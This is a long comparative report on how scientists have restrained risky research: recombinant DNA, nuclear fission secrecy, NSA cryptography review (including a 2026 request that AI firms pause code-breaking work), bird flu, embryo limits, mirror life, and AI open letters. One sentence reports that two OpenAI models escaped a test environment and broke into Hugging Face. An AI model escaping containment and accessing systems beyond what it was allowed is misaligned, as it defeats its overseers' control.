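| Who received the treatment | Two patients, in their body cells | Embryos that became children |
| Ethics approval | None from UCLA; Israel approved a different procedure; one doctor in Italy approved orally | A form with seven signatures, which the hospital suspected were forged |
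| Medical need | Serious disease, with a better treatment already in testing | Healthy embryos, with other ways to avoid HIV |
| Consent | Patients did not know he would use recombinant DNA | A technical form that did not discuss off-target effects |
| First public report | A newspaper, three months after treatment | A magazine, about a month after the twins' birth |
| Main penalty | Lost grants and his post as department head | Three years in prison and a fine |

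Both men went ahead before they had good evidence that the procedure would work, and both had a lot to lose. Cook-Deegan concludes from Cline's case that the lure of fame and of being first is strongest where the possible rewards are very large. A threat to a scientist's reputation may do little to deter him if he expects success to establish it.

Their colleagues, however, behaved differently. Someone who heard a rumour about Cline reported it to an official at an agency with power over his university, and the agency began asking questions before the newspaper story appeared. He Jiankui's American confidants had no such agency. But the rumours about Cline began only after he had treated the patients, so even a working reporting channel could not protect them.

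### Private money and local rules

The 1976 guidelines applied to research that NIH supported. In November 1977 Fredrickson noted a telephone call from Rutter about another experiment at UCSF, in which Boyer's group had made bacteria produce somatostatin, a small hormone. Nobody had sent NIH the usual agreement to follow the guidelines, because Genentech had paid for the work. The university's own approval had also been missing, which Rutter put down to sloppy paperwork. That month Fredrickson concluded that he could not rely on scientists' good behaviour alone, and planned to tighten how the guidelines worked.

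Extending the rules to whole institutions covered company-funded work at universities, but NIH had no power over companies' own laboratories. Cook-Deegan reports that privately funded researchers followed the guidelines voluntarily, and by 1980 companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly were submitting proposals to NIH's committee without having to. They had good reason to cooperate, because members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA within a few years, and a company that ignored the guidelines would have strengthened the case for passing one. None of the bills became law, so the threat of legislation may have encouraged cooperation mainly while Congress was still considering it.

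Towns could bind companies directly. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, stopped recombinant DNA research until residents were satisfied that it was safe. The council lifted the ban in early 1977, after a citizens' committee had studied the matter. Several other local governments passed similar measures. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local regulation helped the commercial industry operate in Greater Boston. The area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world, so binding rules evidently did not drive the industry away.

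### What Asilomar left out

Since the Asilomar conference itself, critics have objected that the scientists there reduced a large social question to one about laboratory safety. On the third day, Science for the People, a group that included molecular biologists, sent participants an open letter arguing that their profession could not regulate this work wisely on its own. The group wanted the pause to continue until the public had more say. Participants never formally discussed the letter at the conference.

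Alexander Capron, one of the few lawyers present, told Michigan Public (2025) that the dangers prompted the meeting, but that most of the scientists there were more excited about getting on with the experiments. The historian Susan Wright, quoted by the advocacy group Biosafety Now in *spineless again*, thinks the meeting was meant to support a decision to let NIH develop voluntary controls. In her view, the organisers therefore had to keep military, industrial and medical uses off the agenda.

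Two of those omissions look worse in hindsight. According to Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, the Soviet Union had recently started a secret biological weapons programme, and members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved. Organisers apparently thought that a recent treaty had settled the question of biological weapons. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how Stanford applied for a patent on basic recombinant DNA methods in November 1974, during the pause. Cobb writes that Berg was horrified when he found out a few weeks before the conference, and that the whole effort would have looked like a get-rich-quick scheme if the news had come out then. Stanford argued that a patent would help to control how people used the technique. Yi finds little evidence that it did, and cites the UCSF breach.

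There is also good evidence that scientists wanted to avoid legislation. At Asilomar, lawyers spent an evening explaining legal liability, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up in charge of the rules. Fredrickson writes that this strengthened the scientists' resolve to unite. After the Senate hearing on UCSF, a National Academy of Sciences committee considered demanding a full inquiry by NIH. Fredrickson urged its members not to, fearing that supporters of legislation would turn it into a public inquisition. If the judge in the patent case was right, a fuller inquiry might have revealed a good deal about what happened at UCSF.

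Defenders reply that the rules were genuine even if they served scientists' own interests. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, call the first NIH guidelines a success. They attribute it to researchers' willingness to pause exciting experiments, a genuine concern for public health, and unusual openness to other disciplines, the press and the public. Walters accepts that the invitation list was narrow but considers this minor compared with the result. NIH's committee met in public from the start, and in late 1978 Fredrickson added members to represent a wider range of views.

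The defenders are right about laboratory accidents, because scientists raised the alarm before anybody was hurt and accepted real restrictions. That success does not answer Wright's criticism, because nobody at Asilomar tried to govern weapons or patents. Benjamin Hurlbut argues in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy at first but eventually bred distrust. His claim is harder to test, since public trust in science has changed for many other reasons.

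For the anniversary in February 2025, organisers took a different approach and brought about 300 people from six continents to Asilomar, including artists, activists and Indigenous participants. A fifth of the attendees were young researchers. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that the historian Luis Campos, who led the planning, described three competing memories of the 1975 conference in his opening speech: a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of good science, and an elite attempt to escape regulation.

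The 1975 meeting had one narrow subject and ended with a vote, whereas the 2025 meeting covered subjects from biological weapons to the ownership of genetic resources and produced 27 separate statements, each needing support from only about a tenth of the participants. Cobb, who attended, considers the statements a starting point for further debate. The wider guest list did not ensure that the hardest subjects came up. He reports that nobody debated the editing of human embryos, and that there was little discussion of experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although the organisers had put those on the agenda.

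## Shorter case histories: nuclear physics, cryptography, flu viruses, embryo research and mirror life

The biologists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 could ask NIH, which funded much of the research, to deal with the problem. Physicists who tried something similar in 1939 had no such funder, and their first attempt failed within weeks.

### Nuclear fission, 1939–1940

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb, would be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw this almost at once, and on 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory was likely to look for the neutrons first. He warned of bombs in the hands of "certain governments" and raised the possibility of not publishing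 such results.

The historian Spencer Weart described what happened next in *Physics Today* in 1976. In March, Szilard's team and Enrico Fermi's, both at Columbia University, detected the neutrons. They sent papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the editors to delay publication. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along because his colleagues had outvoted him. The Paris team had made no promise and published its finding in *Nature* on 18 March.

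The number of neutrons released per split, which was still unpublished, mattered more because it would show whether a chain reaction was likely. At the end of March, Victor Weisskopf, a physicist working with Szilard, cabled Paris to propose that everyone withhold further results. British physicists were willing to join. Joliot-Curie answered that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because a news service had already told the American press about similar work in Washington. He published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons on 22 April, and Columbia released its papers too. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about nuclear explosives.

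Only a few laboratories were doing the work, and most of their leaders agreed to keep their results secret. Joliot-Curie's refusal was enough to end the effort, because the others would then have given up the credit without keeping the secret. He believed in open science and also wanted to be first. It is hard to say which motive led him to refuse, and nobody could have penalised him for acting on either.

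A second attempt in 1940 did much better. Gregory Breit, an American physicist, used a committee of the National Research Council to persuade journal editors to send the committee papers on fission before printing them. If the committee advised delay, the journal could keep the manuscript with its date of receipt, so the author would still get credit for being first. This removed much of the reason to break the agreement. Louis Turner of Princeton wrote a paper in 1940 on how ordinary uranium might yield a new nuclear fuel, and it appeared only in 1946, long after the government's wartime secrecy had replaced the voluntary system.

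Joliot-Curie's objection had also disappeared. After war broke out in Europe, his team put its work on chain reactions in a sealed envelope at the French Academy of Sciences. The war probably did as much as Breit's committee to limit publication, because physicists now had a common enemy as well as a hazard to worry about.

The silence may have greatly affected the German nuclear project. Fermi and Szilard withheld measurements showing that very pure graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. The German physicist Walther Bothe got a discouraging result when he tested graphite himself, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's result mattered. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

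*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews scholars' assessments of this history. Katja Grace found that Szilard had "limited or ambiguous success" at best, although his efforts probably helped bring about the later censorship and made physicists more aware of what their work could lead to. Toby Ord was more sceptical about secrecy, because Soviet spies got into even the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Journals could limit how widely a result spread, but they could not stop spies from obtaining it.

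### Cryptography: review by invitation

Cryptography is the mathematics of keeping information secret. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designs the American government's codes and breaks those of other countries. It had few rivals outside government until the 1970s, when computer scientists began publishing powerful encryption methods. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) describes the agency's fears that open research might expose weaknesses in American codes, or alert a foreign government to flaws in a code that the NSA was already reading.

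The NSA first tried to control research funding. In 1975 it told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American basic research, that only the NSA could lawfully fund cryptography. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982), the NSF's lawyers found no basis for this claim. From 1977 the NSF let the NSA review grant proposals, but said it would not accept objections without reasons. Pierce concludes that the NSA had "acquired control" of NSF funding in the field. That seems too strong, because in 1980 the NSF funded proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the widely used RSA encryption system, despite the NSA's objections. The grants included a clause about reporting results that might need to be secret.

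Other approaches looked like threats. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned an engineering society that papers at its coming symposium might break arms export law. The society held the symposium, but professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing. The NSA's director later said the employee had acted on his own. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, not to disclose the principles of an encryption device he had invented. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disobeyed. The government dropped the order that June, after protests.

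In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up a nine-member group, including Davida, to look for a compromise. The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 it proposed that authors send manuscripts to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The NSA would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The scheme was voluntary, and authors who took part could still ignore the advice.

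Only Davida dissented. He thought nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that could be used against real systems, and that a voluntary scheme could become the first step towards a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It raised security concerns about two, and Wallerstein reports that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. The field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so a good share of authors must have taken part, although he doesn't say how many did not. Taking part was easy. The NSA read papers at the same time as the journals, so an author lost no time unless there was a problem, and MIT already routinely sent the agency its papers. The field also had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another.

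The NSA was less satisfied. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might get past a review that ran alongside publication, and that this would become more likely as companies drew more people into the field. Two years later, Pierce judged that the voluntary system had failed and proposed a law to replace it. He thought it was unconstitutional to use the existing export rules to restrain publications, a view also expressed in a Justice Department memorandum.

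In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on encryption by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, and the company agreed. John Gilmore, a programmer who had obtained a copy and had promised the NSA nothing, posted it on the internet. In the 1990s the government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption by law, and that largely failed too. By then, far more than a few dozen people could write and distribute the software.

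The government's own scientific advisers had doubted secrecy from the start. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an Academy review published in 1982 concluded that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken American security. The argument is especially strong in cryptography, because people trust a code only after many experts have tried and failed to break it.

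### The 2026 request to AI companies

The breakthrough that the NSA had feared came in 2026, and AI companies found it before anybody published it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. These private conversations had been going on since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption outright, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

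The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The *New York Times* reported the request on 3 December, some weeks after the NSA made it. On 2 December the NSA had publicly told operators of national security systems to move at once to post-quantum encryption, a newer set of standards that use different mathematics designed to withstand quantum computers.

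Three days later the two companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries, and were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, called the discovery new and valid.

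The statement did not mention a pause. It defended testing models' ability to break codes, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same things. Yet two unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused at the NSA's request. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), they said Google's work had been at a standstill since November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that all the companies had complied. They may have stopped looking for new attacks while still checking what each new model can do, which would fit both accounts. Outsiders cannot tell, because neither the terms of the request nor the companies' answers are public.

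The pause may also not have been fully voluntary. No law seems to have required it, but VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. A company that needs the government's goodwill to release its next product has a strong reason to agree to a request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government should decide who sees such work.

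Davida's worry soon became relevant again. By early December the NSA had shown the companies draft rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, let the agency see important findings first, and limit what customers could do with commercial models. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Clearances would be a problem for companies that employ foreign experts, and some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work.

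Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of the unnamed sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The 90 days refer to models' general abilities rather than code-breaking, so the comparison is rough, but a long pause would be hard to justify if rivals were that close.

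A short pause is easier to defend. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the American results, and a pause leaves less to steal, though it doesn't prevent independent discovery. It also has a natural end, because the results become less dangerous as people change their encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to change the encryption on their own systems in the first half of 2027. Other organisations will take longer, though, and anyone who has recorded encrypted traffic can try to read it later.

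### Bird flu experiments

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each reported an H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out important details. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced in *Science* and *Nature* that they would stop such experiments for 60 days so that governments and the public could discuss them.

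Like the signers of the 1974 letter, these researchers were giving up their own work. They later extended the pause, which lasted a year with no known breach. The pause did not cover publication, and both papers appeared in full by the summer of 2012, after the advisory board changed its mind.

In January 2013 the researchers declared the pause over. They argued that it was meant to allow time for discussion and new safety policies, and that this had happened in several countries. Anyone working in the United States or with American funding was to wait for the government's conditions, which arrived the next month. The researchers had kept their word, but nobody had learned much during the pause about how likely such a virus was to escape. By August, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 20 colleagues were proposing similar experiments with H7N9, a strain that had started infecting people in China that spring.

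New evidence about laboratory accidents weakened the case for the work in 2014. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that its staff had mishandled anthrax and that one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. In October the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked researchers with other funding to pause voluntarily. The order halted 21 projects, though NIH later exempted ten.

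The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted case-by-case review. *Science* reported in 2019 that the department had approved flu projects in both Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories without announcing it. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the wording used to decide which projects needed review. The rule covered work "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more dangerous pandemic pathogen, but the department had set no standard for judging this. So even a binding rule left room for reinterpretation when a funder decided whether it applied.

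A broader policy from 2024 was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to replace it and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in the meantime. Under the order, violators could lose access to federal life-science grants for up to five years. It also called for a plan to deal with privately funded work. NIH now says that federal policy prohibits such research.

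American policy on these experiments has changed direction several times since 2012. Unlike the signers of a letter, a funder can tighten a rule almost immediately, but a later administration can loosen it just as quickly. One advantage of the researchers' own pause over federal rules was that it directly included scientists abroad. Fouchier, who signed it, worked in Rotterdam, where an American rule could bind him only through his grants.

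### The 14-day limit on human embryos

In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. An American ethics board had suggested the same limit in 1979. The primitive streak, a band of cells that marks where the body will form, appears around that time. After this stage an embryo can rarely split into twins, so some people see it as the beginning of an individual. Others would have preferred an earlier limit, a later one or none at all. The committee wanted a limit that anyone could check by counting days.

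Parliament put the limit into law in 1990. Embryo research in Britain needs a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which cannot license work beyond the limit. A researcher who ignores it can go to prison for up to ten years. At least a dozen countries adopted the limit in law. Others, including the United States, relied on guidelines, such as those of the International Society for Stem Cell Research.

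For three decades the limit barely constrained researchers, because hardly anyone could keep an embryo alive for much more than a week. In May 2016 two teams, one led from Cambridge and the other from Rockefeller University in New York, reported keeping embryos alive for 12 or 13 days. Both teams stopped the experiments to stay within the limit. That same week, three ethics and policy specialists called in *Nature* for the limit to be reconsidered.

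The society kept the ban in its 2016 guidelines but dropped it five years later. In the 2021 version, written by a group that Robin Lovell-Badge chaired, it removed longer embryo culture from the list of prohibited research and asked scientific and public bodies to hold a public discussion. A specialised review could consider individual proposals if a country's people broadly supported longer experiments and its law permitted them. The society openly explained what it had changed, but it did not say how to tell when support was broad enough. The 2015 gene-editing statement had the same weakness.

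For the most part, the society's guideline was stable only while nobody could reach the limit. It lasted from 2006 until five years after the first serious test. Even so, both research teams stopped in time, and no one is known to have gone past day 14 since. The British law has proved harder to change than the guideline. In 2024 the fertility regulator recommended extending the limit to 28 days, but Parliament would have to change the law.

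Relaxing the 14-day limit may not be erosion. New evidence about risk can justify loosening a safety rule, but the Warnock committee was weighing an embryo's moral status against the value of research. Experiments can't measure moral status, though they can show that the research has become more valuable. Scientists who want a 28-day limit say that the third and fourth weeks could explain many miscarriages and birth defects, and that researchers can seldom study those weeks otherwise. This argument was weak in 1984, when nobody could have done the experiments. Still, people who accepted embryo research because of the limit could fairly object that it is moving just when it has started to restrict what scientists can do.

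Scientists have found a partial way around the limit. Since about 2021, several laboratories have grown stem cells into structures that resemble early embryos, and in 2023 a team in Israel described one comparable to an embryo at about day 14. British law does not treat these models as embryos, so the limit does not apply to them. The stem-cell society has written separate rules, which forbid putting a model into a womb or growing one until it could survive outside the womb.

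### Mirror life

Many molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. No such organism exists, and chemists can so far make only some of its parts.

On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirrored one. The viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might miss it too. A mirror bacterium that escaped could then spread and kill people, animals and plants. The scientists published a 299-page technical report with the warning, and thought that creating such an organism would take at least a decade.

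They recommended that nobody try to create mirror life unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe, and they asked funders to announce that they would not support such work. They did not want to stop research on individual mirror molecules, some of which could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. One author, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

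Supporters of the warning set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to pay for further discussion, and scientists met in Paris and Manchester during 2025. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. These recommendations are not binding, and a funder that follows them can stop only work that depends on its grants.

The mirror-life warning avoids several of the earlier problems. It came years before anyone could do the work, when few careers or investments depended on it, whereas Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie when the decisive experiment was weeks away. Any change of course would depend on evidence of safety, which is easier to judge than broad public support, although the warning names no body to judge it. There may also be little to gain from a breach, because drug companies can make many of the mirror molecules they want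 without a mirror organism, and the organism would endanger whoever made it. That danger might not deter a state or group that wanted a weapon.

The weak point is the line between making mirror-image parts and making a whole organism. Scientists at the Manchester meeting debated how early in the process to set limits. A mirror ribosome, the machine a cell uses to build proteins, would help chemists produce mirror drugs, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. If laboratories may build everything except the final organism, a breach will get steadily easier even while everyone complies, as it did under the 2015 gene-editing statement. Stopping earlier would be safer, but researchers would have to give up useful medicines because of a danger that is still theoretical, so more of them would have a reason to object.

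The 14-day limit on embryo research is a reason for caution about the support the warning on mirror life has had so far. Researchers found that limit easy to accept when nobody could culture embryos that long, and pressed to change it once they could. Restraint on mirror life has faced hardly any pressure yet. If it is to last, funders and regulators will have to adopt binding limits while these would still restrict little research.

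| Case | What people agreed | Who could defect | Who could enforce it | How long it held | What ended or saved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 1939: withhold results on neutrons. 1940: let a committee delay papers | Any laboratory in the race | 1939: nobody. 1940: journal editors | 1939: a few weeks. 1940: until wartime secrecy took over | Joliot-Curie's refusal ended the first; war and protected credit saved the second |
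| Cryptography | 1981: send papers to the NSA for advice. 2026: reportedly pause research | Any author; in 2026, also foreign companies | 1981: nobody. 2026: the government, through informal pressure | 1981: judged a failure by 1984. 2026: since about October | The field outgrew the first; the second may depend on draft rules and foreign rivals |
| Bird flu | 2012: researchers pause their own work. 2014: a halt to new federal funding | Flu laboratories; later, those without federal money | 2012: nobody. 2014: federal funders | One year, then three years | New policies ended both; an order in 2025 restored a halt |
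| 14-day limit | No embryo kept beyond 14 days | The few teams able to reach the limit | A regulator and courts in Britain; funders and institutions elsewhere | British law since 1990; the stem-cell society's ban from 2006 to 2021 | New techniques put pressure on the guideline; law has protected the limit |
| Mirror life | Nobody should create a mirror organism | Nobody yet; later, private or state laboratories | Funders, for those who need their money | Since December 2024 | Nobody can yet do the work |

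## AI researchers' open letters and statements, 2015–2026

In July 2015, five months before the Washington summit on gene editing, thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They asked governments to act and promised nothing about their own work. Most AI statements since then have done the same, though two texts from 2017 and 2018 set rules for the people who signed them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, organised these three texts and two of the later ones.

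### Rules for the signers

In January 2017 the institute held an invitation-only conference at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed in 1975 to resume work on recombinant DNA. Participants adopted 23 voluntary principles for AI, each supported by at least 90% of them. The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and Elon Musk. Under one principle, teams building AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Under another, AI systems that build better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement, "must be subject to strict safety and control measures".

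Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, compare these principles with the biologists' conferences. They call many of the principles vague and inconsistent, and see the whole process as a way for industry to keep control of how AI is governed. The vagueness is easier to document than the motive. For example, nobody set a standard for "strict", so any company can describe its own measures that way. NIH turned the biologists' 1975 statement into binding rules, but no funder or regulator did the same for the AI principles, although California's legislature endorsed them in 2018. In September 2023 Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that technology executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

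The July 2018 pledge was much more specific. About 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision. DeepMind signed as an organisation, and Hassabis and Musk signed as individuals. The signatories also asked governments to pass laws against such weapons.

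There is no public record of a signer breaking the pledge, but nobody monitors it, and arms makers that never signed can still build the weapons. Governments have not closed this gap with a treaty. In November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate one. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Because the conference worked by consensus, states settled for a plan to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal status is still open. A campaigner at the conference said that armies are already deploying autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield.

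In June 2018, a month before the pledge, Google set itself a broader limit. After employees protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon, the company said it would not pursue AI for weapons or for other technologies meant mainly to injure people. On 4 February 2025 it removed that limit, along with one on surveillance. Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

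Google openly revised a rule it had written itself. The change also looks like erosion, because the executives cited competition and a more dangerous world rather than any finding that AI weapons were safer than people had thought in 2018. Dropping the limit did not in itself break the 2018 pledge that DeepMind signed, because its parent company can sell armies AI for weapons that leave the decision to fire to a person.

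### The six-month pause

The best-known AI letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. The organisers explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw systems already in use.

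More than 30,000 people signed the letter. No laboratory announced a pause, but it is a little less clear what the laboratories did in practice. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time", so the company nearest the letter's limit may have stayed within it for a while for its own reasons. Google was meanwhile training Gemini to compete with GPT-4.

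Musk registered his AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the letter he signed appeared. The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* describes him as launching the company after he signed. He announced it publicly in July and released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, also signed, and his company released new language models in April.

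Neither man clearly broke the letter's terms, since the first Grok and Stability's models were weaker than GPT-4. The letter's design was flawed because it set the limit at the level of the leading model. This restrained the leader and perhaps one or two rivals, while everyone behind them could sign, keep training and catch up. Unlike the biologists of 1974, most signers of the 2023 letter were asking a handful of other people to stop.

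### Requests to governments

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, all signed. The statement contained no request to anyone in particular, so they gave up nothing by signing and could not breach it. All three companies went on building more powerful systems. The statement did make it respectable to discuss the risk of extinction. That November, 28 countries at a British summit declared that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

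The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to agree "by the end of 2026" on red lines, meaning things that AI must never do or be used for, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. George Church and Jennifer Doudna, who both figure in the history of embryo editing, also signed, although Doudna had not joined the 2019 call for a moratorium in her own field.

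The campaign gives examples of red lines, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but it endorses none of them and leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats. This helped to gather a broad coalition but postponed the hardest part, which is deciding what the red lines are. The World Economic Forum (2025) notes that a ban on advising people about weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because whether advice is effective depends on the user's intent and existing knowledge.

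With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not agreed on red lines and show no sign of doing so in time, though they are discussing AI more. It came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly in September, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That month the UN's human rights chief was still calling for red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). But President Trump told the assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The most concrete result was a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents.

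In late November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). That timetable ends about eleven months after the campaign's deadline. He was speaking at a summit in Barbados, where participants also urged support for an initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

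The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, goes further than the other statements by calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would end only with scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". More than 800 people signed on the first day, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), and the count later passed 71,000. No government has adopted the prohibition. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the British politician Darren Jones has called for a multinational treaty on the "safe and regulated development" of superintelligence. Such a treaty would be a much smaller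 step than a prohibition.

Few people who could build superintelligence signed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, none of them company leaders. The only chief executive of a major developer on the list is Peng Zhang of the Chinese company z.AI.

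Nine months later, employees of the same companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in far larger numbers. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Andrew Trask counted 1,095 signers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff on LinkedIn, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text.

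The request was much milder, which must explain part of the difference. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. OpenAI had also just disclosed that two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, complained that the text was "softpedaling" the danger. Thezvi replied that it went about as far as it could while still attracting those signatures.

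Eight weeks after the employees published their request, Trump told the UN that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in".

### A verdict on one company

The signers of *The MisAnthropic Statement* of 18 November 2026 wrote that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it "is not a safe AI company". The statement does not bind its signers or ask for a law. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety organised the statement and that it appeared a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. The signers also accused Anthropic of weakening its safety policy in February by dropping promises to pause on its own. Futurism reports that Anthropic said it made the change because a lone pause could let the developers with "the weakest protections" set the pace.

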